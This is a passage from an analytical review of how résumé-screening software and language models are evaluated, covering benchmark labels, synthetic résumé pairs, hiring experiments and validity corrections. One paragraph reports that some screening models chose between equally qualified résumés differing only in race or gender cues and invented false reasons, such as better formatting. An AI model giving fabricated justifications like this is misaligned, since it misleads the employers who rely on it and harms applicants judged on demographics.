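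The models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, reached a balanced accuracy of 52% to 57%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives a system accepts and the share of negatives it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The cosine similarity between the text of the résumé and the posting did worse than guessing. Its AUC was 0.40, so a satisfactory pair had more similar texts than an unsatisfactory one in only 40% of comparisons. People may mostly look at jobs that resemble their own résumés, in which case similarity would do little to distinguish the pairs, but the result still counts against the idea that more overlap means a better applicant.

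Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on TF-IDF word weights to predict whether HR would be satisfied with an applicant. Its accuracy was 60% to 61% with both the résumé and the posting, 53% to 54% with only the résumé, and 63% with only the posting, so it did best without any information about the applicant. Presumably some postings lead to a satisfied mark much more often than others, and a classifier can learn which ones. That raises its accuracy across many jobs but doesn't help rank applicants for the same job, because they all have the same posting.

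Yu and colleagues reached an nDCG@10 of 0.83 on what appears to be data from the same competition. They trained on thousands of its labels and again counted unlabelled résumés in their lists as negatives. Using GPT-5 lowered the score to 0.75, from 0.80 for the older matching model. A developer could thus say that predicting these employers' opinions is nearly impossible or nearly solved, depending on the test.

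Other tests use past hiring decisions as labels. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) asked language models to score résumés for relevance and to give "extra weight to identical core responsibilities". Castleman and colleagues say it measured accuracy by overlap with people employers had already hired. A high score on such a test shows that the software favours people like earlier hires, including any the employer later regretted hiring.

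Interview invitations depend on whom the recruiter saw. In the private recruitment data that guided the design of EHR-Bench, the positive examples for one search task were people whom recruiters had scheduled for assessment after seeing them in search results, and the negative examples were a sample of other people. If the old search software put someone on page ten, the recruiter probably never opened that résumé. A new system can therefore score well partly by repeating the old system's ranking.

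Passing an interview is a more informative label because someone has spoken to the applicant, but it exists only for people who got that far. The private data behind EHR-Bench also record who passed a final interview, but these results were used to determine whether two people or two jobs were alike. The labels for predicting fit were the company screeners' earlier decisions to pass or reject a résumé. The in-house production system reproduced those decisions with a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 66% for the best of five language models.

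### Annotators' ratings

An annotator reads a résumé and a posting and judges how well they fit, usually without hiring anybody. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used three recruitment professionals, with an average of 18 years' experience, to check three fictitious résumés designed as strong, middling and weak applications. The résumés' mean scores were 76, 55 and 33. Individual scores varied, but all three professionals ranked the résumés in the same order. Software that reproduces this order can tell an obviously strong application from an obviously weak one, but most real shortlisting decisions are between more closely matched applications.

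Yang and colleagues added 486 pairs with annotators' labels to their benchmark. An in-house model suggested a label for each pair, and recruitment experts confirmed or changed it. The final labels were 162 matches and 324 non-matches. The same twelve language models, given the same instructions, reached a balanced accuracy of 84% to 95% on these pairs.

The gap of about 30 to 40 percentage points comes more from the labels than from the models. The experts read two texts and applied written guidelines, which is nearly the same task the models had. The suggestions they were given also came from a model, which may have pulled some of their answers towards those a model would give. The HR staff who labelled the other 900 pairs had the same texts but could apply their own standards.

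When two annotators independently judged 125 pairs, their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People with the same guidelines therefore reach similar answers, but this doesn't settle which labels are better, because neither the annotators nor the HR staff saw the applicants work. A vendor could truthfully advertise 55% or 95% accuracy for the same product, depending on which labels it used.

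Language models now do some of the annotation too. In *PJB*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 297 postings and 197,674 résumés from the search logs of CareerInternational, the recruitment company where they work. Several search programs retrieved candidates for each posting. One language model filtered out weak candidates, a second classified the rest as competent for the job or not, and people checked the results for about 20% of the postings. This process produced 2,242 positive labels.

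Every other pair counts as a negative, including pairs that no model or person judged. A suitable résumé that the search programs missed therefore lowers the score of any new system that finds it. The company's model reached an nDCG@10 of 0.21, and a general-purpose embedding model of the same size reached 0.06. The company's model is clearly better at finding résumés that the labelling process accepted. But nobody knows how many of its "wrong" answers were suitable, so its low score doesn't mean that it usually recommends unsuitable people.

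### Résumé categories

Some collections label each résumé only with an occupation, such as accounting or nursing, and use résumés from every other occupation as negative examples. High accuracy on these collections shows that the software can recognise an accountant's résumé, but not that it can tell good accountants from bad ones, because both have the same label.

Even on this task, scores depend heavily on the text. In EHR-Bench, the language models scored between 38 and 45 out of 100 on real profiles and between 85 and 99 on artificial résumés. Two of the twelve tested models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, had written the artificial résumés. The real profiles had a median length of 219 characters, about a quarter of the length of the artificial ones. Artificial résumés also tend to state the occupation clearly, because the models that wrote them started from an occupation.

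Researchers can turn categories into fit labels by treating a résumé and a posting from the same occupation as a match. The program that accepted every support agent would then be 100% accurate. Yang and colleagues show how obvious mismatches can make accuracy misleading in a related task, judging whether two jobs are similar. The models correctly called at least 99.5% of pairs from different occupations dissimilar. But they wrongly called 77% to 95% of pairs similar when both jobs were in the same occupation and experts had judged them dissimilar. Employers mostly need help with comparisons within an occupation.

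### Synthetic pairs

Researchers who create the résumés can decide in advance which one is better. Castleman and colleagues used the rule that a valid screener must prefer an applicant who has every relevant qualification another has, plus at least one more. They had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write résumé versions that differed by one, two or three qualifications. A larger difference should make the choice easier. The screening model could pick either résumé or decline to choose. For four of the nine screening models, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the better résumé, first for résumés written by Claude and then for those written by Gemini.

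| Screening model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87, 93 | 97, 99 | 99, 99 |
| GPT-5 | 83, 90 | 93, 98 | 98, 99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50, 59 | 74, 90 | 86, 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44, 50 | 66, 77 | 76, 88 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% but did worse on close pairs, which are probably common among applicants for a competitive job. Most models' mistakes were failures to choose. These made up 94% of Llama 3.3 70B's errors, which is why it can score below 50%. An employer could send those cases to a person, which is much better than rejecting the stronger applicant. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

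The researchers also gave the models pairs of résumés that described the same qualifications in different words, and added names, awards or memberships that suggested race or gender. The correct response was to decline to choose. Some models chose anyway and generated false explanations, such as better formatting when both résumés were formatted alike. The researchers altered real résumés from a Reddit forum in the same way. On these, the share of correct choices in pairs with unequal qualifications fell by an average of 9 percentage points.

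The study is a good test of whether a screener notices what a résumé contains. But real applicants rarely differ so neatly. One may have the degree and the other the experience, and the rule can't rank them. The rule also treats all listed qualifications as equally important. Some pairs differed in a soft skill, which the researchers identified by words such as "passion" and "curiosity". In those pairs, a screener gets credit for preferring the applicant who claims more passion, and it is doubtful that this claim predicts anything about the applicant's work.

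Fofanah (2026), in *The Algorithmic Barrier*, used synthetic pairs to compare keyword and semantic screening. The simulation gave each of 1,000 applicants a set of skills and each job a set of required skills, from a list of 35. The 500 applicants who had at least 80% of the required skills were labelled "qualified". The program generated the text after these labels were set, choosing at random between different names for each skill, such as a synonym or an acronym.

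The keyword filter passed applicants whose résumés contained at least 40% of the required terms. The semantic method compared embeddings of the two texts and passed pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.49. Precision is the share of passed applicants who were qualified, and recall is the share of qualified applicants who passed. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

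| Screening method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Semantic, cut-off 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Semantic, cut-off 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Pass everyone | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The keyword filter rejected 239 qualified applicants, while the semantic method rejected 51. But the semantic method also passed about 290 of the 500 unqualified applicants, compared with about 30 for the filter. F1 is a poor measure here because passing every applicant would give a higher F1 than using the keyword filter.

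Semantic matching was bound to reject fewer qualified applicants because of wording. The labels depend only on skills, so changing the words can't change who is qualified and can only hide skills from a program that looks for exact words. Suppose a job requires five skills, an applicant has all five, and the filter needs to find two. If each skill has a 70% chance of appearing under another name, the applicant passes only 47% of the time, compared with more than 99% if the chance is 10%. Whoever sets that chance largely decides how well keyword matching does. In Fofanah's results, the filter's F1 fell from 0.92 with little variation in wording to 0.28 with a lot, while the semantic method's fell from 0.73 to 0.69.

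Fofanah acknowledges that the direction of the result was expected and that the simulation doesn't measure how often real employers lose applicants this way. A different simulation could favour keywords just as surely, for example by giving many applicants Portuguese for jobs that need Spanish. The assumption that applicants' wording is random is also questionable. Someone who has used Zendesk for years will usually call it Zendesk, so knowing the standard term may be weak evidence of experience.

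Even with this advantage, semantic matching wasn't better overall. With a cut-off of 0.60, it found about as many qualified applicants as the keyword filter, but its precision was 0.75, compared with 0.90 for the filter. The simulation supports using semantic matching to find people whom a filter would miss, if a recruiter then reads the results. Fofanah recommends the same, as part of a proposal for JobOS, a system that would help applicants present their skills to employers' software.

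### From agreement to performance

A defender of label accuracy could argue that recruiters' judgements predict performance, so a score that agrees with recruiters must predict it too. Correlations don't work that way. Let S be the score, R the recruiter's rating and P performance. If we know how strongly R correlates with the other two, the correlation between S and P must lie between these limits:

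r(S,P) = r(S,R) × r(R,P) ± √[(1 − r(S,R)²) × (1 − r(R,P)²)]

The first part is the link between score and performance that runs through the recruiter's rating. The second is the most that everything else can add or subtract. Scores and performance both vary in ways unrelated to the rating, and those variations could be positively or negatively correlated with each other.

When agreement is 0.60 and the recruiter's validity is 0.20, the score's validity can range from −0.66 to 0.90 (0.12 ± 0.78), as given earlier. If the parts of the score and of job performance that the recruiter's ratings don't explain have a correlation of −0.15, the score's validity is about zero. This could happen if recruiters valued both relevant experience and polished writing, and the software mainly picked up the polish.

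More agreement narrows the range, but slowly. The table keeps the recruiter's validity at 0.20.

| Score's correlation with ratings | If the ratings carry the whole link | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.12 | −0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Agreement with the recruiter has to exceed 0.98 before we can be sure that the score correlates positively with performance. The extremes are unrealistic, since no known hiring method predicts performance with a correlation near 0.90. But even if the parts of the score and of performance that the recruiter's rating doesn't explain correlate only between −0.2 and 0.2, a score with 0.60 agreement could have a validity from −0.04 to 0.28, so it could be useless or better than the recruiter. These limits also assume that agreement and validity are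 measured on the same people, but agreement is usually measured on all applicants and validity only on those hired.

In the preface to the doctoral dissertation *Predicting Employee Performance Using Text Data from Resumes*, Weaver (2017) recalls an early plan to rely on an even looser argument, "the transitive property". The argument was that because researchers had used text analysis to identify writers' sex and mood, and even to predict share prices, it could also be used to evaluate résumés. Weaver calls that argument flimsy and looked for a better one. But one of the dissertation's main hypotheses is still a chain of inferences, that certain kinds of words reflect verbal ability and consequently predict job performance.

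Weaver tested both links, which few studies do. The participants were 809 full-time workers, recruited online, who uploaded their résumés, took a vocabulary test and rated their own performance. The program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count measured the percentage of each résumé's words in categories such as conjunctions. Vocabulary test scores correlated 0.29 with the share of words longer than six letters, 0.28 with the share of conjunctions and 0.17 with self-rated task performance.

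If measured ability fully explained the link between word use and performance, long words and conjunctions would each correlate about 0.05 with performance. The observed correlations were 0.15 for long words and 0.19 for conjunctions, so something other than measured ability must explain most of the relation. It might be a real difference between workers, or people who took more care over the study may have uploaded fuller résumés and given themselves better ratings.

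The relation also depended on how the data were analysed. When Weaver used seven word categories together to predict performance, allowing for sex and length of service, none was a statistically significant predictor. In an exploratory analysis, an index combining five of the categories did predict performance, with a standardised weight of 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the vocabulary test. The main regressions had left out 142 résumés with fewer than 100 words, but the reported degrees of freedom show that the exploratory analysis included them, which may partly explain the different result.

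When the analysis included both the index and the vocabulary test, the index had the larger weight. It should have added little if it measured only the same ability as the test, so the result counts against Weaver's conclusion that the index could replace a test of cognitive ability and save employers the cost of testing. Some of the index's contribution could still be ability that the short vocabulary test missed, but the rest is unexplained. The outcome was also current workers' opinion of their own work, so the study can't show whether the words in an applicant's résumé predict how an employer will later rate that person's work.

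## Do match scores predict who gets hired?

When recruiters open applications in score order, the score predicts who gets hired even if it measures nothing. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, and the recruiter reads the 40 résumés with the highest scores and hires four of those applicants at random. Even if the software had assigned the scores at random, a randomly chosen hire would outscore a randomly chosen applicant who wasn't hired 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91), because the recruiter never read the other 160 résumés.

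We can learn little about a score from its relation to hiring unless the people making the decisions couldn't see the score or the order it produced. Even recruiters who read every résumé may rely on a recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied this by having 528 people screen candidates for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models that preferred candidates of a particular race. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, attributes the 90% figure to research at the University of Washington.

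### How often does software reject people unread?

The best-known figures on automatic rejection come from *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), which reports a survey of more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. For high-skill jobs, 88% of employers agreed that their hiring process screens out qualified candidates because they don't match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed for middle-skill jobs. Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture produced the report together. Accenture contributed staff and expertise free of charge, and Fuller is a paid member of an Accenture programme.

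News coverage presented this as software rejecting millions of people by mistake. ERE's *Are Evil ATS Robots Secretly Eating People's Resumes*, a reply from a recruiting trade site, objects that employers choose the filters and keep using them despite knowing that they lose good applicants this way. College Recruiter's *Yes, Virginia, ATS do reject candidates based on the keywords* (2024), an article from a job board, argues that even without a filter, software rejects applicants when it ranks them so low that no recruiter opens their applications. The article cites Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit alleging that Workday's software screened out applicants, disproportionately Black, Hispanic and older people, before any recruiter saw them.

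ERE is right about who is responsible, and College Recruiter about the effect on the applicant. For our question, deleting an application and putting it on page ten are equivalent, because in both cases the software's score helps decide who gets hired.

The survey doesn't measure how often employers lose good candidates this way. The 88% and 94% are shares of employers, not applicants, so an employer that occasionally loses one good candidate counts as much as one that loses hundreds. The executives were also giving their opinions in January and February 2020, not reporting figures from their systems. About 78% of them estimated that filtering eliminated at least half of the candidates for middle-skill jobs, but many of those candidates may have been unqualified. Records of which applications recruiters opened would settle the matter, but neither side of the dispute presents any.

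The survey's percentages are also easy to misread because they are shares of different groups. According to the survey, 94% of employers used recruiting software to filter or rank candidates for middle-skill jobs. But only 63% had such software, so the 94% must be a share of those employers, or about 59% of all employers. Even *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) quotes it as a share of all respondents. Similarly, 48% of employers that filtered or ranked these candidates rejected anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history, which would be about 28% of all employers. That is still a lot, but a rule about employment gaps is not a keyword match score, so it tells us little about how such scores affect hiring.

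Other answers suggest that employers don't insist on a full match. Of the executives, 47% said that no more than half of their recent middle-skill hires had met every requirement in the posting, and only 21% said that all of their high-skill hires had. Postings are also often old, as 72% of employers reused an existing one for middle-skill jobs with few or no changes. A keyword score based on such a posting may penalise applicants for lacking things the employer no longer cares about.

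Fuller and colleagues also report that companies that deliberately hired "hidden workers", such as carers, veterans and the long-term unemployed, rated them above their peers on productivity, attendance and quality of work. But these employers were judging their own hiring policy, and nobody had compared the workers' résumé scores with their performance.

### Agreement with trained assessors

Campion, Campion and colleagues (2016), in *Initial Investigation Into Computer Scoring of Candidate Essays for Personnel Selection*, tested whether software could reproduce the judgement of professional assessors. They used nearly 46,000 applications to a large federal employer, which often receives 15,000 or more a year for a few hundred professional jobs. One of the four researchers worked for Campion Services, a private company.

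Each applicant wrote six essays of about 200 words, describing accomplishments that showed skills such as leadership. Applicants also listed their past jobs, duties, employers and special skills, and took several employment tests. Three trained assessors read all this and independently rated each applicant on six competencies. The sum of their ratings determined who went on to the next stage.

The researchers used IBM software to extract up to 5,000 common terms from each kind of text. They grouped synonyms by hand, then used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the assessors' ratings. Without the manual work, the computer's scores correlated with the ratings in the low 0.40s. More than 200 hours of work raised the correlation to 0.60. The researchers had chosen that target because individual assessors agreed with each other about that well.

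On 6,259 applications held out of the training data, the computer's scores for the six competencies correlated between 0.59 and 0.65 with the sum of three assessors' ratings. Individual assessors' agreement with each other averaged 0.61, so Campion and colleagues conclude that the computer was as reliable as a single human rater. That is a little generous, because the sum of three ratings is a steadier target than one assessor's rating. With agreement of 0.61 between individuals, one assessor should correlate about 0.71 with the sum of three others, slightly more than the computer did.

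Most of the agreement came from the essays, which résumés don't include. The table shows how strongly each source of information correlated with the assessors' ratings.

| Source | Correlation with ratings, across six competencies |
|---|---|
| Essays | 0.49 to 0.54 |
| Test scores, education and other numerical data | 0.37 to 0.50 |
| Duties in past jobs | 0.32 to 0.42 |
| Past job titles | 0.24 to 0.32 |
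| Past employers | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Special skills | 0.21 to 0.27 |

The special skills field is the closest to the keywords on a résumé, and it was among the weakest.

Even with this level of agreement, the computer and the assessors would make many different decisions. Campion and colleagues calculated that if the employer had used the computer to eliminate the bottom third of applicants, it would have lost 1,347 of the 13,687 people who actually passed this stage, or about one in ten. The employer instead replaced one of the three assessors with the computer, which is a more sensible use of such a score.

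The computer's scores also predicted results at the next stage, which consisted of a group discussion, a management exercise and a structured interview. Although the model was trained to imitate the assessors, its scores correlated more strongly with those results (0.25) than the assessors' own ratings did (0.13). After correction for range restriction, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.17.

The computer may have predicted the next stage better than the assessors mainly because it gave the employment tests more weight, with the text contributing little. Its competency scores correlated 0.50 to 0.59 with the total test score, while the assessors' ratings correlated only 0.14 to 0.21. Campion and colleagues had no data on job performance, but a later study for the US Air Force, described in Purdue University's *Scoring a Job Application*, did.

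### Can a model trained on past decisions improve on them?

Hiring involves several decisions, and a screening model trained on the later ones can improve on the earlier ones. This is why machine-learned screening can do more than copy an employer's past decisions, despite the common objection that it can't.

Suppose recruiters prefer graduates of elite colleges, although only 20% of them would pass the interview, compared with 60% of applicants from other colleges. The recruiters interview 70% of the elite graduates and 30% of the others. Offers then go to 0.70 × 0.20 = 14% of all elite applicants and 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of the rest, so a model trained to predict offers gives higher scores to applicants from other colleges. If the recruiters followed their preference more consistently, and interviewed 90% of the elite graduates and 10% of the others, the figures would be 18% and 6%, and the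 model would repeat their mistake by giving elite graduates higher scores.

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues formally that a model can learn to correct recruiters' mistakes if the recruiters are inconsistent. Inconsistent recruiters sometimes interview people they would normally reject, and the model can learn from the results what the recruiters are missing. The larger the mistake, the less inconsistency is needed to correct it.

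Cowgill then tested a model in a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The model used applicants' education, work history and self-reported skills, as well as how often each word appeared on the résumé. This method is much closer to keyword scoring than the essay study's was, but it didn't compare résumés with a job posting. Instead, the model learned from several hundred thousand past applications which words and facts predicted a job offer.

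The model scored about 40,000 applications and flagged some 800 people who had at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer. The company automatically interviewed a random half of them. For the other half, a human screener decided whom to interview, as usual. The interviewers and applicants didn't know about the experiment, so the score couldn't influence the interview results. This avoids the circularity that makes most hiring data hard to interpret.

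In the usual process, about 50 of every 100 flagged applicants got an interview. The automatic interviews added about 30 more, whom human screeners would have rejected, most often for a lack of qualifications. Of these extra interviewees, 37% passed and received an offer. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the model and the screeners favoured. About 87% of the extra interviewees who received an offer accepted it. This rate was also higher than the comparison group's, by either 15% or 18%, as the draft gives both figures.

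This is good evidence that a model can do more than copy the screeners, because they had the same résumés and turned down people who did well in interviews. But the interviewers defined success, so if they all favoured confident talkers, a model trained on offers would learn to score signs of confidence highly.

Cowgill found that the extra people hired through the model were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured by the lines of code they added and deleted per day. The company didn't reward programmers for these numbers, and colleagues reviewed all new code, so programmers had little reason to pad it. Still, a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines.

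The sample is also small. If about 400 people were in the automatic-interview group, the figures above imply roughly 120 extra interviews, 44 offers and 39 hires. The March 2020 draft leaves several comparison figures blank, and Cowgill (2023) still listed the study as a working paper in an academic CV. Random assignment makes the interview result fairly convincing, but a few dozen programmers are too few to support a claim about productivity.

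The experiment also measured how much screeners defer to software. For the applicants with automatic interviews, the company told screeners what the model had chosen and asked whether they agreed. Excluding applicants who withdrew, the screeners agreed in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when they judged similar applicants without knowing the model's choice. An employer that shows recruiters the score before asking whether they agree with it will therefore overestimate how well it matches their independent judgement. The screeners' ratings of these applicants predicted interview results when used alone, but did not improve the prediction once Cowgill accounted for the model's ranking.

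### Estimates from past applications

Li and colleagues asked a similar question using historical records, so their models didn't affect who was interviewed or hired. Their data covered 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. Human screeners rejected 95% of applicants at the first stage, and the company hired about 10% of the people it interviewed.

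Li and colleagues built two models to predict whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. Both used recorded facts such as degrees, work history, referrals, race and gender, not the wording of the résumé. The standard model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploratory model gave a bonus to applicants with unusual characteristics, because the employer would learn more from interviewing them. Both models were trained only on interviewed applicants, so a screener's rejection didn't count as proof that someone was unsuitable.

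The standard model's AUC was 0.64 among interviewed applicants, which is useful but far from perfect. The screeners' preferences were less predictive. The company hired 17% of the applicants whom only the model placed in the top half, and 7% of those whom only the screeners would have placed there.

The researchers had to estimate how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. To do this, they gave extra weight to interviewed people who resembled the applicants a model would choose. They estimated that the company would have hired 32% of the standard model's choices and 27% of the exploratory model's, compared with 10% of the people its screeners actually chose. These estimates assume that screeners didn't reject people for good reasons that are missing from the data.

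The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, which gives a partial check on that assumption. People who got past strict screeners did no better in interviews than those who got past lenient ones, though they should have if screeners could spot weaknesses that the data missed.

Random assignment also let the researchers study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their screener was lenient. The company hired an estimated 8.5% of those with above-median scores on the standard model and 5.6% of those with below-median scores. This difference is barely larger than its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence favours the models, but the threefold improvement depends far more on the statistical adjustment than on the random assignment.

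The copying objection also partly applies here. The standard model would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic people among interviewees from 9.4% to 4.2%, while the exploratory model, which had a similar estimated hiring rate, would have raised it to 24.3%.

The company had performance ratings for only 180 hires and promotion records for 233. Applicants whom the screeners would have preferred were less likely to receive the top rating. The researchers compared ratings and promotions with four versions of the models' scores, and two of the eight comparisons showed a positive relation that was significant at the 5% level. Only 13% of workers, about 23 people, got the top rating, so these results are weak evidence on whether the models find better workers, and Li and colleagues call them noisy.

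These studies support learned weights, not keyword matching in general. Neither Cowgill nor Li and colleagues tested whether applicants whose résumés more closely resembled the posting were more likely to get an interview. The closest test is in EHR-Bench, where text similarity did worse than guessing. *A Brave New World of Hiring* reports that an AI tool predicted applicants' later employment much better than recruiters did, but that experiment used asynchronous interviews, in which applicants answer questions without a live interviewer.

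### Teachers in Washington, DC

*Teacher Applicant Hiring and Teacher Performance* (Jacob, Rockoff and colleagues, 2018) compares what predicted hiring with what predicted performance among people who applied to teach in Washington's public schools between 2011 and 2013. The researchers were consultants to the school district, and the Smith Richardson Foundation funded the work.

The district scored applicants on a written assessment, an interview and a sample lesson. It put those who passed on a recommended list, in alphabetical order, but school principals made the hiring decisions and could also recruit elsewhere. In 2013, about 7% of applicants just below the pass mark for the sample lesson received a job offer, compared with about 45% of those just above it. Applicants that close to the pass mark were probably almost equally good teachers, so most of this jump came from being on the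 list. An analysis that left out the list would greatly overestimate how much principals cared about the difference in scores.

Applicants' academic background, including university grades, had almost no relation to whether they were hired. But it strongly predicted their performance, which the district measured mainly by observing lessons. Jacob and colleagues combined the academic and screening measures into an index of predicted performance. Teachers in the top quarter of the index performed 0.71 standard deviations better than those in the bottom quarter. For comparison, new teachers who stayed for three years improved by an average of 0.37 standard deviations.

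Applicants with high predicted performance were hardly more likely to be hired. Some may have turned the district down for other jobs, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the group was also hardly more likely to receive offers. Training résumé software on these principals' choices would have produced software that ignores grades, and a test against the same choices would have scored this as correct.

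Other school districts may be better at choosing teachers. In Los Angeles, applicants' screening scores predicted both who got a job and how much the new teachers later contributed to students' achievement, according to Bruno and Strunk's abstract in the American Economic Association's *Improving Selection of Job Applicants* (2019). The scores didn't predict which teachers stayed.

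## What distorts the measured link between a résumé score and later performance?

An employer can compare résumé scores with job performance only among the people it hired, and it often has to rely on a supervisor's opinion of their work. Both limitations usually make a useful score look less predictive than it is. Other problems can make a worthless score look useful or a useful one look harmful, so researchers can't correct every study by adjusting its correlation upwards.

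### Range restriction

Suppose a résumé score correlates 0.20 with performance among all applicants, and a company hires the top fifth by score. The people it hires all have high scores, so the small differences between those scores explain little of the variation in their work. The correlation among them is:

r(hired) = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among hires divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, hiring the top fifth makes u about 0.47, and a correlation of 0.20 among all applicants falls to 0.095 among hires. It would fall to 0.12 if the company hired the top half and to 0.076 if it hired the top 5%. To reverse the calculation, a researcher puts the correlation among hires into the same formula and replaces u with 1/u.

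This version of the formula applies when the employer hires on the score alone, which almost never happens. More often, the employer hires on an overall judgement, Z, that partly agrees with the score, S. The correlation between the score and performance, P, is then:

r(hired) = [r(S,P) − k × r(S,Z) × r(Z,P)] ÷ √{[1 − k × r(S,Z)²] × [1 − k × r(Z,P)²]}

The number k measures how much hiring narrows the range of Z, the employer's judgement, and it is 0.78 if the employer hires the top fifth. Suppose the résumé score correlates 0.20 with performance and 0.50 with the employer's judgement. If that judgement predicts performance only through what it shares with the score, it correlates 0.10 with performance, and the score's correlation with performance among hires is 0.18. If the judgement also picks up other strengths and correlates 0.30 with performance, the score's correlation among hires falls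 to 0.096. If the judgement correlates 0.50 with performance, the score's correlation among hires is almost zero. A résumé score can therefore look less predictive when the rest of the hiring process is better at predicting performance.

Résumé-screening software can score every application on file, so an employer can calculate u instead of guessing it. But Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) warn in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that the usual formulas don't directly fit hiring in several stages with a pass mark at each.

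They also point out that restriction leaves the slope of the relation unbiased if the employer hires directly on the score. In the earlier customer support example, a difference of one standard deviation in applicants' scores corresponded to 0.8 more requests a day. The estimate would still average 0.8 if the company hired only the top fifth instead of everybody, but the narrower range of scores would make it less precise.

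### Unreliable performance measures

Random errors in the criterion also weaken the correlation:

r(observed) = r(error-free criterion) × √(reliability of the criterion)

For supervisors' ratings, the relevant reliability is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and estimated it at 0.65 overall, 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers. With a reliability of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.20 between résumé score and performance would be measured as 0.16. If the company also hires only the top fifth by score, the measured correlation falls to 0.077.

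Performance measures based on counting output also contain error. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, give the example of supermarket cashiers, whose speed in one week correlated 0.80 with their speed in another. Averaging their speed over four weeks raised the reliability to 0.95.

Sackett and colleagues advise correcting for unreliability first and range restriction second, because reliability is usually estimated among people who already have the job. Dividing 0.077 by √0.65 gives 0.095, and the range restriction formula then raises it back to 0.20. Personnel psychologists call the result operational validity. It is corrected for measurement error in job performance but not in the résumé score, because employers have to make decisions using the score with its errors.

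Researchers correct validity estimates for unreliability in performance ratings, and assuming a lower reliability produces a higher estimate. Sackett and colleagues raised their estimate for assessment centres, which test candidates with simulated work tasks, from 0.29 to 0.33 because an early version of a meta-analysis put the reliability of managers' ratings at 0.46. The published version put it at 0.57, which would raise the estimate only to about 0.30.

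### How much should researchers correct?

Psychologists agree on the basic formulas for correcting for range restriction but disagree about how much of it typical studies have. For many years, their standard reference was a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put the corrected validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that this figure and many others were too high because reviewers had corrected too much for range restriction.

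Sackett and colleagues' argument depends on whether a study is predictive or concurrent. In a predictive study, researchers score applicants and measure their performance later, while in a concurrent study they test people who already have the job. If the employer hired those people without using the test, hiring narrowed the range of test scores only to the extent that the test correlates with whatever the employer did use. According to Sackett and colleagues, different selection methods almost always correlate less than 0.50 with each other, so the narrowing is usually small.

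Concurrent studies normally have no data on applicants, so reviewers calculated u from predictive studies, where range restriction can be severe. They then applied the same correction to every study, although about 80% were concurrent.

The correction for ability tests relied on a u of 0.67, which Hunter had estimated from studies of a US government aptitude test. That value raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.36. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues prefer a u of 0.86, from a later reanalysis of the same studies, which raises 0.25 only to 0.29.

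Oh and colleagues reply that a lack of data on applicants doesn't show that there was no range restriction. They would take the standard deviation from national test norms and reduce it, because applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce. Sackett's own earlier research put that difference at about 10%.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) adds that employers often hire 30% or fewer of their applicants, and that a test may overlap much more with the employer's judgement than Sackett and colleagues suppose. It also objects to the 2022 review's use of the Case IV formula, which assumes that the employer's judgement predicts performance only through the test. This objection is serious because, in the example above, that assumption made the difference between a correlation of 0.18 among hires and one of 0.096.

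Both sides cite a 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues. Oh, Mendoza and Le quote its finding that predictive and concurrent studies produce roughly equal correlations. Sackett and colleagues point out that the same sentence goes on to say correlations are lower when the employer used the test to hire. For ability tests, the average correlation was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer didn't use the test to hire, and 0.26 in those where it did. These averages support Sackett and colleagues' claim that the same correction shouldn't be applied to every study, but they don't show how much range restriction there was in the concurrent studies.

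Fine (2025) compared the validity of one assessment tool among employees and applicants at two large financial institutions. Each group had more than 2,800 people, and there was no range restriction among the applicants. The correlations didn't differ significantly, so a large correction to the employees' figure would have overstated validity. The testing company Midot lists this study on its website.

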